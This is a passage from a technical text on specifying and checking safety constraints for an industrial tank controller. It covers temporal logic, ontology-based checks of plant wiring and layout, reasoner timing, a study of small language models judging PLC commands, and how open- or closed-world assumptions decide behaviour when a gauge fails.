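The simplest form of constraint is a limit on the state of the plant. Engineers write it as h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and h is a function that is positive on the safe side of the limit. For the tank, with L as the level in metres,

h(x) = 2.70 − L.

At 1.80 m the value is 0.90, and at 2.75 m it is −0.05. The value shows how much margin remains as well as whether the limit is met, which is useful later for proofs that the limit holds. A range needs two functions, one for each end, and h is the smaller of the two. The temperature T of the heat store in the Darmstadt factory had to stay between 45 and 85 °C during production, so h would be the smaller of T − 45 and 85 − T.

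This form suits hazards that depend only on the current state of the process, such as overfilling, overpressure or overheating. It cannot express constraints that depend on past events. For example, a limit on the level cannot express the rule that the inlet valve must stay shut after a trip until someone has inspected the tank, because the level can be the same before and after the inspection.

A precondition applies to a command instead. For example, "Turn the heater on" is acceptable only if the level is above 0.50 m. Interlocks usually take this form, which suits hazards that a command creates immediately. However, a precondition applies only at the moment of the command, so a heater switched on at 0.60 m can still be running at 0.40 m without violating it. A precondition also cannot require an action, so a controller that never closes the inlet valve violates no precondition.

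Some hazards come from the speed of a change. Heating a cold vessel too fast can crack its lining at a temperature that would be harmless an hour later, so the constraint limits the rise in degrees per minute. Such a constraint does not limit the value itself, so a level that rises by a millimetre a minute will eventually pass 2.70 m.

Rates are also harder to measure than values. Two successive readings of the tank's gauge can differ by 4 cm while the liquid stands still, because one may be 2 cm low and the next 2 cm high. Checking a limit of 1 cm/s from one cycle to the next would therefore raise constant false alarms. Over a minute, the same error changes the measured rate by less than 0.07 cm/s. A jump of 10 cm in one second means that the gauge or its wiring is faulty, because the true level can rise only 1 cm in that time and the error can add only 4 cm.

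### Rules over time

Order, duration and reaction need a language with time in it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run of the system as a sequence of steps, called a trace, and adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →). Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, use five:

| Operator | Meaning | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
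| G A ("globally") | A holds at every step | G(heater on → level above 0.50 m) |
| F A ("finally") | A holds now or at some later step | G(close command → F valve shut) |
| X A ("next") | A holds at the next step | G(gauge fault → X heater off) |
| A U B ("until") | B holds at some step, and A holds at every step before it | heater off U level above 0.50 m |
| A R B ("release") | B holds up to and including the step at which A first holds, or for ever if A never does | G(trip → (operator reset R valve shut)) |

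The last example is the inspection rule that a limit on the level could not express.

F sets no deadline, so a valve that shuts a year after the command still satisfies the second example, and no finite record of the plant can show a violation. Signal temporal logic (STL) solves this by attaching times and measured quantities to the operators. For example, G(close command → F[0,10 s] valve shut) allows the ten seconds the valve needs to shut, and a monitor can detect a violation if the valve has not shut by then.

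Petzold and von Hanxleden translate each kind of unsafe command into a formula. Let c stand for the dangerous situation and a for sending the command. A command that must not occur in that situation becomes G(c → not a). A command that goes on too long becomes

G((c and a) → X(not c → not a)),

where c now stands for the situation in which the command is proper. If the command is on during that situation and the situation then ends, the command has to be off.

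"Not provided" is less simple because it has two readings. The constraint can require the controller to send the command at every step while the situation lasts, or at least once before it ends. For the tank, one close command is enough if the valve stays where the last command put it, but the controller has to keep sending the command if the valve reopens when the signal stops. The English sentence "the controller must close the valve when the level is high" could mean either.

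Published formulas can be wrong too. An earlier translation by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rendered "too late" as G((c → a) and not (c U a)), where c is the situation and a is the command. Petzold and von Hanxleden show that a controller violates this formula even if it sends the command at once and keeps sending it. No controller can satisfy the formula once the situation arises, because withholding the command violates the first half and sending it violates the second. A verification tool would therefore reject every design, including correct ones.

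Their own formula for "too early" is sound but narrow, because it forbids the command only at the last step before the situation becomes safe. A heater that runs dry for a while and switches off one cycle before the level passes 0.50 m would satisfy it. The plain prohibition, G(level at or below 0.50 m → heater off), is the right choice for this hazard, even though "too early" describes the mistake well in English.

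People find such errors hard to see. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, a set of temporal-logic specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. The participants had to judge whether every plan that met the specification would win. They were right in 45% of cases on average, and were wrong more than half the time when a specification allowed a losing plan. Presenting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference. A board game played by volunteers differs from a plant review, so the 45% figure should not be applied there. The tendency to approve faulty specifications is more worrying, since a reviewer's job is to find faults. A reviewer will probably do better with a few example traces, including some that the formula ought to reject.

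Language models can write the formulas, but they have a similar weakness. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that the several models it tested mostly succeeded with clear trigger-and-response rules but did much worse with permissions and exclusions. On one requirement, they often wrote the "if … then" in the wrong direction. The rule that the tank's heater may run only if the level is above 0.50 m is a permission. The correct formula is "heater on" implies "level above 0.50 m". The reversed formula would require the heater to run whenever the level is above 0.50 m.

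A proof may not expose a mistake of this kind, so it is worth doing both a proof and a human review. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of specifications for computer programs, human review and attempts at proof together found errors in 14 of 300 reference problems, but only 3 of the 14 were found by both methods. In the cases that only the reviewers caught, a proof had already succeeded, but it proved the wrong statement.

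### Requirements on the structure of the plant

Some requirements, such as "the tank has two independent level gauges", concern how the plant is built and never appear in a trace. Two gauges that share a cable give correct readings until the cable breaks, so no limit, precondition or temporal formula over those readings can distinguish them from independent gauges.

In a typical case given by the New South Wales Department of Planning, one failed input/output card, the module that connects field wiring to a controller, can cut off several measurements and commands at once. A structural requirement must therefore name what the two gauges may not share, such as a card, a power supply, a pipe connection or a maintenance procedure. Engineers check it against drawings and wiring lists, or with rules in an ontology, a machine-readable model of the plant. This form suits hazards in which a single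 fault defeats several protections. It does not show whether the current level is safe, so it is always used with the other forms.

### The information that a check needs

A checker cannot apply even a well-written constraint unless it receives the values in it. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied this problem in language models that judge typed commands to industrial controllers. In their leading example, an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone reaching in. The model should allow the command if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but deny the identical text if something interrupts the beams.

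The proof that text alone cannot suffice is short. Take a command c and two states, s₁ and s₂, that need opposite answers. A checker that sees only c receives the same input twice. If it is deterministic, it gives the same answer twice and is wrong once. If it answers at random, giving the answer that is right for s₁ with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and in s₂ with probability 1 − q. The expected number of right answers is

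q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, whatever q is. Better training or a larger model changes nothing here, because the missing fact is not in the input.

Taukoor and colleagues use this to build an "answerability audit". It tests whether the checker's input determines the right answer, then gives the checker the same command in two states that need opposite answers. The checker earns a point only if it gets both right. They wrote 15 pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 pairs, only one variable differs. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" is right at a tank level of 50% and wrong at 96%.

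Four language models judged 50 combinations of command and state, including the 15 pairs. Of the 50 combinations, 33 were unsafe and 17 were safe. The models first received only the command text, then the command text with the plant's rules, and finally the command text with the rules and the state values. Each model answered five times, and its most frequent answer counted as its judgment.

| Model | Right answers of 50, text only | Pairs of 15, text only | Pairs, with rules | Pairs, with rules and state | Right answers of 50, with rules and state |
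|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 18 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 43 |

Without state information, no model got more than one pair right, and the few successes came from models answering identical prompts differently. Providing the rules alone did not help, because the two prompts in each pair were still identical.

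Raw accuracy would have been misleading because the test held more unsafe cases than safe ones. On text alone, the larger model, Mistral Small, scored 66% by denying every command, and Mistral 7B scored 34% by allowing every command. With the proportions of safe and unsafe cases reversed, the ranking would have reversed too. Even with state, Llama denied 94% of commands, which an operator would not tolerate for long before switching the checker off. It got 34 of 50 cases right but no pairs.

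Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in each pair to test whether the models used the values or merely reacted to the presence of extra text. Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in 4 and Llama in 1. The better models did follow the values, but the test does not show whether they reasoned about them or matched patterns.

The models had to answer "allow" or "deny" and could not ask for more information. When given rules without state, Qwen gave no clear verdict in 37 of the 50 cases, and Llama gave none in 15. In some replies, the models pointed out that a value was missing and then assumed one. A checker in a plant should be allowed to answer "unknown".

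The information needed to check a command depends on the form of the constraint. The rules are enough to check whether a command asks for a value outside its permitted range. Mistral 7B denied 8 of 35 such out-of-range commands without the rules and 32 with them. Checking a precondition also requires the equipment's current state. Content guardrails, which are models that flag harmful text, were given neither the rules nor the state. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands that were dangerous because they violated an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

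The test is small. The researchers wrote the commands, chose the states and made up most of the rules; only those for the filling station come from a real PLC program. They did not run any commands on real or simulated equipment. The state values were complete, correct and current, which plant data often are not. A simple program that applies the rules scored 15 out of 15, but the same rules had defined the right answers, so the score confirms only that the inputs were sufficient. The four models are also fairly small, so their scores are weak evidence about larger ones. The proof has none of these limits and holds for any checker, including a learned controller that lacks a sensor.

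### How specifications fail

Rueß and Burton trace many gaps in specifications to conditions that nobody considered during design. Gaps also have other causes, and each kind of failure needs its own check.

The threshold in a rule can be wrong. A valve that starts to close at a gauge reading of 2.70 m, for instance, lets the liquid reach 2.78 m. A mix-up of units can do more damage. Suppose someone copies a rule from a plant that measures level in percent, and it lets the valve stay open below 96. This tank's gauge reads in metres and never gets near 96, so the rule never shuts the valve and the tank overflows. Someone who did not write the rule should derive the threshold again from the physical limit, with every margin written out, and then try the worst case, in which inflow is full, the gauge reads 2 cm low and the command arrives a whole cycle late.

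A missing operating mode is harder to notice, because every written rule may be correct. When a worker climbs into the empty tank to clean it, the level is zero, h(x) is near its maximum, and every constraint written so far allows the controller to open the inlet valve. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises HAZOP teams to cover start-up, shutdown and commissioning as well as normal running. Cleaning and repair should be covered too. A grid of modes against hazards works well as a check, provided every cell holds a constraint or a stated reason for having none.

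Rules can also conflict. One engineer might require the inlet valve to shut above a reading of 2.62 m, while another, worried about local boiling, requires it to stay open while the heater runs. At 2.65 m with the heater on, no valve command satisfies both. Petzold and von Hanxleden's method for generating a controller assumes that engineers have already removed such conflicts. A solver can search for a reachable state in which no combination of commands meets all the rules. In this example, the search would show that the controller can satisfy both rules by switching the heater off as it shuts the valve. Where no such remedy exists, someone has to decide which rule takes priority and record the decision before the conflict arises in operation.

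Finally, a constraint may depend on a variable that nobody measures. The hazard at the tank's heater is an overheated surface, which the rule about 0.50 m of liquid addresses only indirectly. Leveson and Thomas advise checking that the feedback needed for each responsibility exists. In practice, this means tracing every variable in every constraint to a row in the record with a working source. The answerability audit gives a more precise test, which is to look for two states of the plant that produce the same readings but need opposite answers. A clean heater and one coated in limescale, both under 0.60 m of liquid, are such a pair. The level gauge cannot distinguish them, so the owner has to fit a temperature sensor to the heater or make regular descaling part of the constraint.

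## Building a knowledge-based safety model of the plant

The constraints written so far apply to one tank with one gauge and one inlet valve. If the owner adds a second tank, or an electrician moves the gauge's cable to another input card, someone has to check whether each constraint still holds. A knowledge-based safety model stores the plant's equipment, functions, locations and wiring, along with the requirements for each kind of equipment. A program can then check any arrangement of the plant for violations, including arrangements that nobody anticipated when writing the requirements.

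The model helps most with structural requirements, such as the requirement that the high-level switch be independent of the gauge. Checking this takes facts about cards, cables, power supplies and valves, which are usually spread across several drawings, whereas checking the level against 2.70 m only means comparing one reading with one number.

### The parts of the model

Engineers usually build such a model as an ontology in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Its basic statements link two things by a relation, as in "valve V1 feeds tank T1". General axioms describe kinds of things and apply to every plant of the type, while particular facts describe the equipment of one plant at one time. Alongside OWL, engineers can use the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) for rules, SPARQL for queries, and the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) for checking the data.

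| Part | What it does | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| General axiom (OWL) | Describes a kind of thing or a relation | Nothing is both a valve and a gauge |
| Particular fact (OWL) | Describes one object | Valve V1 feeds tank T1 |
| Reasoner | Derives what follows from axioms and facts, and reports contradictions | It reports an error if the data make V1 both a valve and a gauge |
| SWRL rule | Adds a fact wherever a pattern of other facts occurs | If a controller operates a valve and the valve feeds a tank, the controller can fill that tank |
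| SPARQL query | Lists everything that fits a pattern | List every valve that both the learned controller and the emergency shut-off operate |
| SHACL shape | Rejects data that lack a required form | Every gauge must have exactly one recorded error |

The query in the table returns the inlet valve for the tank as first described, but returns nothing once the owner fits a second valve for the shut-off.

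The reasoner is useful when a violation depends on a chain of facts. Suppose the high-level switch and the gauge both connect to input card C1, which draws its power from supply P1. The model then holds three facts: the switch depends on C1, the gauge depends on C1, and C1 depends on P1. One axiom makes "depends on" transitive, so if A depends on B and B depends on C, then A depends on C. The reasoner can then derive that the switch and the gauge both depend on P1. A query for anything both devices depend on returns C1 and P1.

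If an electrician moves the switch to a new card, C2, the first finding disappears. The second remains if C2 also draws power from P1, and someone who compared only the card numbers would miss it. The same query works unchanged for a plant with forty tanks.

### Checking a layout that keeps changing

Factories that often rearrange their machines have a strong reason to automate such checks, because a manual safety review can take much longer than the rearrangement. *Semi-Automated Verification of Functional Safety Configurations* (Acker, 2025), a thesis at TU Wien, applies this approach to the emergency-stop buttons of an imaginary factory. A removable opaque wall separates two rooms of robots, and a control room has windows onto both. Operators can also plug portable control panels, each with its own stop button, into the robot stations.

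Acker simplified the requirements from ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. The most demanding one requires each button to stop every machine visible from it. If someone removes a wall between two rooms, buttons in one room must also stop machines in the other, even though the buttons and wiring are unchanged.

He first drew the requirements and components in SysML, a diagram language for systems engineering, and converted the component diagrams by hand into OWL classes and relations. SWRL rules then derived which machines each button stops and which machines are visible from it. Each of the eight safety requirements became a SPARQL query that searches for violations, such as "an active button and a visible machine that it does not stop", so an empty result counts as a pass.

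The checks ran on four configurations: the original layout, one with a machine disconnected from the safety network, one without the wall, and one with a new, unconfigured machine. They gave the expected result each time, with a readable message for each violation. Acker had to try many tools to achieve this.

| Tool | Acker's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQL inside Protégé, a free ontology editor | Rejected | It ignored facts that the reasoner had derived |
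| Snap-SPARQL, an add-on for Protégé | Used only to draft queries | It included derived facts but lacked a way to write "no such fact exists" |
| SQWRL, a query version of SWRL | Rejected | It could not search for things that lack a property |
| SHACL with SPARQL inside it | Rejected for safety requirements | It was cumbersome and could not subtract one set of results from another |
| SWRL with the Pellet reasoner | Used to derive facts | The rules were readable, and Pellet could justify its results |
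| Plain SHACL | Used to validate the data | It could require a value to be present |
| SPARQL in Apache Jena, a separate program | Used for the final checks | It could subtract results and run many queries from a script |

Most of these failures occur because a safety violation often consists of something missing, such as a button without a connection, and OWL and SWRL do not treat a missing fact as false.

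The working combination also relies on someone remembering, for every configuration, to have Protégé export the derived facts to the file that Jena reads. If they forget, the file contains no facts about which machines are visible, so the visibility query finds nothing and the layout passes. A script for real use should reject any file without the exported facts.

The reasoner did catch one of Acker's mistakes. While entering data, he made a stop signal start from a machine instead of from its button. One axiom required such signals to start from buttons, so the reasoner derived that the machine was a button. This was a contradiction only because Acker had also declared that nothing is both a machine and a button.

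### When a check finds nothing

Much of the work stayed manual, and visibility was the hardest part. Acker grouped places into zones within which everything is visible from everywhere, because recording individual pairs of places in view of each other can leave errors when a wall goes up. If a new wall separates the first of three places in a row from the second, deleting that pair still leaves the first and third recorded as in view of each other, although the wall separates them too. A SWRL rule marks any zone that contains both sides of a wall, SHACL rejects the marked zone, and a person corrects it.

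This catches a zone that is too large but not one that is missing. When the wall comes out, someone has to enter a new zone that covers both rooms, and Acker acknowledges that he cannot ensure that every necessary zone exists. If nobody enters it, the model has no fact placing the robots in view of the buttons next door, and the query returns an empty result, as it would for a safe layout. His test of the removed wall could reveal the visibility problem only because the model already contained the right zone.

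Another of Acker's queries looks for a machine that is running even though someone has pressed a button that should stop it. In the basic model, every button is released, so the query finds nothing and passes, whatever the buttons would do when pressed. Acker notes that the model stores states but not the transitions between them. Checking whether pressing a button stops the machine requires temporal formulas and a model of the control program, because it concerns behaviour over time.

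Missing data caused similar trouble in a much larger model. In *Ontology-based approach for analyzing nuclear overall I&C architectures*, Pakonen and Mätäsniemi (2021) modelled the control systems of a proposed American version of the European Pressurised Water Reactor to check defence in depth, the principle that a plant needs several layers of protection and that a failure in one must not disable the next. They entered 24 control systems, 156 functions and 35 interfaces from public licensing documents, then wrote queries about separation, electrical isolation, communication, diversity, safety classes and failure tolerance.

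The documents did not give enough information about the equipment's rooms and cabinets to assess physical separation. If a model lacks these locations, a query for safety equipment that shares a cabinet with ordinary equipment returns nothing, and a reader could easily conclude that the two are separated. One remedy is a SHACL shape that rejects every device without a recorded location, so that validation reports the missing data before anyone runs the safety query.

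### When a check finds something

With their other queries, Pakonen and Mätäsniemi found, among other things, that the reactor's hardwired backup system uses the same trip breakers as the main protection system and the same operator panels for a manual trip. The backup is meant to shut down the reactor if a software fault disables the main system. Three control systems with four redundant divisions each had only one gateway and one service unit. The backup system also had four divisions but only two redundant power supplies.

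An ontology makes such queries shorter than spreadsheet searches. One query finds anything that supports both a safety system and an ordinary one. It needs only the relation "supports", because the ontology lists power supply and ventilation as kinds of support. If engineers add compressed air as another kind, the query covers it without any changes.

However, a finding is not necessarily a fault. Complete separation would make the plant expensive, complex and hard to maintain, so Pakonen and Mätäsniemi expect some of the shared parts to be deliberate compromises. They took many of the requirements from their own experience and had to assume the safety class of each function. The findings also include many interfaces because the documents did not state that they were electrically isolated. The isolators may be missing, or the documents may simply not mention them. The results are therefore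 good evidence that the method finds dependencies, but only weak evidence about the safety of the reactor.

The same caution applies to the tank. If both inlet valves have springs that close them when the power fails, the failure of a shared power supply cannot hold them open. An engineer should record that reason next to the finding. Otherwise the finding will reappear in every run, and people will soon stop reading the list.

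A later dataset from VTT, the Finnish research centre where both researchers worked, adds a second case, the NuScale small modular reactor (*Analyzing defense-in-depth properties of nuclear power plant instrumentation and control system architectures*, 2023). This gives some reason to think that engineers can reuse the general axioms from plant to plant, which matters because writing them takes a lot of effort.

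Some design principles, such as diversity between systems, are a matter of degree. *Formal Verification of Nonfunctional Requirements of Overall Instrumentation and Control Architectures* (Ovsiannikova, Pakonen and colleagues, 2024) combines queries into a score for the diversity of two systems. It presents the calculation as a function block diagram, a notation that control engineers already use for programs, and also defines the method in the logic language Prolog.

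In their example, the main protection system and its backup scored 0.5 points for using different technologies, 0.167 for different architectures and 0.175 for differences in equipment manufacture, for a total of 0.842. They did not get the 0.333 points available for different approaches within one technology.

The total is less informative than it looks. Under the scoring rules, which follow guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the architecture criterion counts as met whenever the technologies differ, so that single difference earned both 0.5 and 0.167. Adding the scores also lets strength in one respect offset weakness in another, as the reward did in the Darmstadt heating network. An assessor will learn more from the tool's other function, which traces a score back to the query results that determined it. The tool is a prototype, and so far only the project team has evaluated it.

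### From requirements to the PLC program

An ontology can also hold the requirements that a control program must meet. Neupane and Mehrpouyan, in *An Ontology-Based Framework for Formal Verification of Safety and Security Properties*, built one for part of a chemical process in which a PLC controls three supply tanks, their pumps and a mixer. They used the reasoner to look for conflicts among the requirements before verifying the program against them.

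The reasoner found a conflict between security and safety requirements. Users had to log in before operating a switch, logging in took at least a minute, and someone had to be able to operate the emergency stop within 30 seconds. Each requirement is reasonable, but nobody can meet all three. A SWRL rule compares the two times and reports a violation if logging in takes at least as long as the permitted time. Anyone who thinks to write that rule has more or less found the conflict already, but the rule becomes useful later, when someone changes a login time or adds another switch without remembering the first discussion.

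To check the PLC program, Neupane and Mehrpouyan translated their SWRL rules into queries for UPPAAL, a model checker that searches all reachable states of a model with clocks. They modelled the PLC logic and the components separately in UPPAAL's notation. One query tested whether all three intake pumps could ever run together, since three pumps at 2 litres per second each reach the pipe's limit of 6. Another tested whether a pump could run while its supply tank was empty. UPPAAL found no state in which either happened.

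The translation needs as much checking as the program. In the ontology, the rule about the empty tank reports a violation if the amount of liquid is below zero, which can never happen. The UPPAAL query correctly uses "zero or less". Here the difference happened to fix the rule, but the opposite mistake would have let the proof succeed despite a real fault.

The published translation algorithm has a related problem. Its final formula means "in some reachable state, if p then q", which is true if p is false in even one such state. The two queries that Neupane and Mehrpouyan show have a different form, which checks directly whether the forbidden combination can occur.

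Checking the ontology's 313 axioms for consistency took an average of 80 milliseconds on a laptop. Translating five rules took 780 milliseconds, and each model check took about three seconds. These times are fine for offline work but may be too slow for a PLC, whose whole scan can be shorter than the consistency check alone. The tank's one-second cycle seems to leave enough time for an 80-millisecond check, but an average does not show how long the slowest check takes.

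### Certifying the model and its reasoner

If a reasoner has to approve commands while the plant is running, an assessor needs evidence that the model is correct, that the reasoner draws correct conclusions from it, and that the answer arrives in time. The aerospace company Thales faced all three demands with an assistant for pilots. *Towards the Deployment of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Critical Systems*, by De-Grancey and Audouy, explains that the assistant should notice when the destination airport becomes unreachable, tell the crew why, and suggest alternatives. It uses general axioms about aviation and particular facts about the current flight.

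Certification in this field requires a knowledge base to contain everything its task needs and nothing more. De-Grancey and Audouy started from a published aviation ontology with 1,177 classes and 34,576 axioms, and cut it down to 97 classes and 5,989 axioms. Choosing what to keep took considerable expertise in ontologies, which ordinary software engineers lack. Published measures of ontology quality helped only a little. A shallower hierarchy clearly makes explanations simpler, but they found some of the other measures hard to interpret.

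An assessor has less to examine in a smaller model, but someone has to justify each deletion. For the tank, an engineer might remove the class "cleaning mode" because the learned controller does no cleaning. The remaining model would be consistent, but it would allow the controller to open the inlet valve while a worker is inside the tank.

To test the assistant, the team wrote sets of facts by hand, varied them, and planted contradictions in some. The assistant gave the expected output, and gave the same output when a test was repeated. It was required to respond within 1,000 milliseconds. Over at least 100 runs of each test, query times were steady, but the times for checking consistency, explaining errors and finding their root causes varied widely and sometimes exceeded the limit. De-Grancey and Audouy point out that reasoners for this kind of OWL are known to perform poorly above about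 1,000 axioms, and their reduced model still had six times as many.

Each second of reasoning lowers the threshold for closing the tank's valve by 1 cm, just as an older gauge reading does. Calculating that threshold therefore requires an upper bound on the reasoning time. Faster hardware shortens the typical time but does not guarantee a maximum.

The second limit, which De-Grancey and Audouy acknowledge, is that the tests could not show that the assistant works for every possible set of facts. The number of sets doubles with each true-or-false fact added. At one test per second, covering the roughly one million sets for 20 facts would take 12 days, and covering those for 30 facts would take 34 years.

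For less critical tasks, they suggest generating tests automatically, although they knew of no tool that could generate contradictions in an ontology. For highly critical tasks, they would prefer a formal demonstration based on decidability. A logic is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Decidability doesn't limit how long the procedure takes, so separate evidence is needed that it will finish in time. The program that implements the procedure in the plant may also contain errors, which a proof of decidability doesn't rule out.

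### Keeping the reasoner out of the control cycle

The simplest way around the timing problem is to reason offline, before the plant starts and again after each change. Acker's checks work this way and produce a report for an engineer, so a slow run delays the report but does not affect any valve. Offline checking is enough for most structural requirements because the wiring does not change between control cycles. His portable panels are an exception because operators can plug them in during a shift, so the check must finish before the panel becomes active.

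Offline reasoning can generate the rule that a PLC uses to check a tank's level, although it cannot check the level itself, which changes every second. The model holds each tank's surface area, inflow, valve closing time and gauge error. From these, a query can add up the margins and generate the PLC's threshold, which is 2.62 m for the example tank. In a second tank with twice the surface area but otherwise the same equipment, the level rises half as fast. Its margins are 2 cm for the gauge, 0.5 cm for one cycle and 2.5 cm for the closing valve, so its threshold is 2.65 m. Each PLC program needs only one comparison, which takes almost no time.

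Rules about yes-or-no facts can be compiled in the same way. If permission to start the heater depends on six such facts, there are 64 combinations. Engineers can run the reasoner on all of them and store the answers in a table, where the PLC looks up the answer for the current combination. This removes both of Thales's difficulties for that rule, because the lookup time is short and predictable and the tests cover every case. With 30 facts the table would have about a billion entries, so the method depends on limiting the number of facts in each rule.

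Compiling also makes the reasoner a development tool in the safety argument, so an assessor can judge its output without trusting the reasoner itself. Engineers can calculate the threshold independently and use a verifier such as the one by Dantas and colleagues to prove that the PLC code applies it. They should do this for every generated rule, given how easily "below zero" became "zero or less" in the chemical process.

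A plant with too many combinations for a table can still run a reasoner in operation if the logic is restricted. OWL 2, the current version of OWL, has standard subsets called profiles. According to Acker, the EL profile suits large class hierarchies, QL suits queries over many facts, and RL keeps reasoning time polynomial in the ontology's size. The plant's rules need restricting too, because unrestricted SWRL rules can make a decidable ontology undecidable. The usual restriction is to apply them only to objects named in the model.

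However, these profiles restrict what engineers can state. None of them allows the axiom "every tank has an overflow pipe or a high-level switch", because an "or" in the conclusion can force a reasoner to explore each possibility. Engineers can often express such a requirement as a query instead. Polynomial growth in reasoning time does not guarantee that a reasoner will meet a deadline, so the owner would still have to cap the number of facts and establish the longest reasoning time on the plant's own hardware.

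De-Grancey and Audouy list further options, including parallel reasoning and incremental reasoning, which updates earlier conclusions instead of starting over. These may well bring the usual reasoning time under a second, but an assessor would also ask about the worst case, which is harder to predict when the amount of computation depends on what changed since the last run.

The example tank does not need a reasoner during operation. An offline check can confirm that the switch, the gauge and the two valves share nothing they should not, and the PLC can apply the level and heater thresholds as plain comparisons. A reasoner is worth including in the control cycle only when the relevant relations change during operation, for instance when mobile robots move between rooms and change which machines are in view of each stop button.

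## Choosing open-world or closed-world reasoning

A search of the plant model for devices that share a cabinet may return nothing because no devices share one or because nobody recorded the cabinets. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that does not follow from the model counts as false, whereas under the open-world assumption it counts as unknown. OWL reasoners use the open-world assumption, while ordinary databases and Prolog use the closed-world one, so engineers often choose an assumption by accident when they pick a tool.

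The choice between open-world and closed-world reasoning can determine whether a heater runs dry, but the wording of the rule and the kind of fact that is missing matter just as much.

### The two assumptions

The standard definitions come from Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Let KB be the facts and rules in the model, let A be a statement, and let KB ⊢ A mean that A has a proof from KB. In an open world, only proofs count. A is true if KB ⊢ A, false if KB ⊢ not A, and unknown if neither proof exists. In a closed world, the failure to find a proof counts as well:

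if KB ⊬ A, assume not A.

Here A must be a simple positive statement about named things, such as "valve V1 feeds tank T1". If the rule also covered negative statements, a model with no information about V1 would imply both that V1 feeds T1 and that it does not.

Even with this restriction, closing the world can produce a contradiction. Suppose the model includes the rule that the tank's level is either low or adequate, and the gauge has failed. Neither "low" nor "adequate" can be proved, so the closed-world rule makes both false, which contradicts the model. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a Horn database, in which no rule has the conclusion "A or B". Simple interlock rules usually have Horn form, so a program made of them will run without error while it treats the level as neither low nor adequate. Logicians later weakened the closed-world rule for databases that do contain such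 an "or", so that it leaves both halves undecided.

Keith Clark described a computer procedure for closed-world reasoning in *Negation as Failure* (1978). To establish "not A", a program tries every way of proving A and concludes "not A" if they all fail. If a rule makes the search loop forever, the program gives no answer. Clark justified the procedure by reading the rules for each property as a complete definition. For example, if a program's only rule about low levels is "the level is low if the gauge reads 0.52 m or less", Clark's reading is that the level is low if *and only if* the gauge reads 0.52 m or less. A dead gauge gives no reading, so the program concludes that the level is not low.

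People who have worked with databases are used to treating missing facts as false. A review by Imielinski (1999) credits Reiter with observing that queries in SQL, the usual database language, assume a closed world. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) separately states two other assumptions that databases rely on. The unique-name assumption is that different names refer to different things, and the domain closure assumption is that nothing exists apart from the things in the database. OWL makes none of these three assumptions unless someone writes them into the model, so an engineer who moves a plant database into an ontology can no longer take them for granted.

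### Conclusions that later facts overturn

Open-world reasoning as in OWL is monotonic, which means that adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. If KB ⊢ A, then KB ∪ {B} ⊢ A for any fact B, because the original proof still holds. Closed-world reasoning is not monotonic, because a conclusion that depends on the absence of a fact no longer follows once that fact is added.

Suppose a worker is inside a tank and the badge reader's message is two seconds late. A closed-world checker finds no record of anyone in the tank and permits the inlet valve to open. When the message arrives, the checker withdraws permission, but the valve has already begun to open. The verdict changed even though the worker was in the tank the whole time. An open-world checker could not have proved that nobody was in the tank, either before or after the message arrived.

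The limit on each reading's age still applies under monotonic reasoning, because the plant can change after a reading. If the level was above 0.50 m at 10:00, no later reading can make that false, but the level at 10:00 does not justify running the heater at 10:30.

In the classical logic behind OWL, everything follows from a contradiction. If one message reports valve V1 as open, another reports it as shut, and the model rules out both at once, then "the heater may run" and its opposite both follow. A program that checks only whether the permission follows will find that it does. The program must therefore check the model for consistency first, and must not act on a permission derived from an inconsistent model.

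### A dead gauge and two wordings of one rule

The tank's heater may run only when the level is above 0.50 m. An engineer can write this as a prohibition, "deny the heater if the level is low", or as a permission, "permit the heater only if an adequate level is confirmed". The two rules produce the same result when the gauge works. They produce different results when the gauge has failed and the model contains no information about the level.

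| Wording | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the heater if the level is low | "Low" is false, so the heater may run | "Low" is unknown, so no denial follows |
| Permit the heater only if an adequate level is confirmed | "Adequate" is false, so the heater stays off | "Adequate" is unknown, so no permission follows |

Under closed-world reasoning, the wording of the rule alone determines whether the heater runs dry. A reviewer who checks the two rules against a list of levels from empty to full will find no difference between them, because they differ only when no level is available.

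Under open-world reasoning, neither wording produces a command. The verdict is "unknown", and someone has to write another rule that turns it into an action. Without that rule, the PLC code determines the action by default. Code that runs the heater unless it receives a denial treats "unknown" as "permit", so the outcome for the tank is the same as in the upper left cell of the table, even though the reasoner is open-world.

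Some rules are worded as permissions but work like prohibitions. For example, the condition in "Permit the heater if no low-level alarm is active" holds whenever the alarm system is switched off. Reviewers should therefore check whether missing data could satisfy each condition in a rule. Conditions with this problem usually contain "no", "not" or "unless".

Which wording is cautious also depends on the command. The rule "Permit the inlet valve to close only if a high level is confirmed" keeps the valve open if the level gauge fails, even though it reads like a careful permission. For commands that bring the plant to its safe state, the controller should be allowed to give them unless there is a confirmed reason not to.

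If the gauge sticks at 1.80 m instead of giving no reading, the model contains a level that is confirmed and adequate but false, and all four combinations allow the heater to run. World assumptions deal only with missing information, so a plant needs other means, such as a second gauge, to catch wrong information.

### A relief valve that nobody listed

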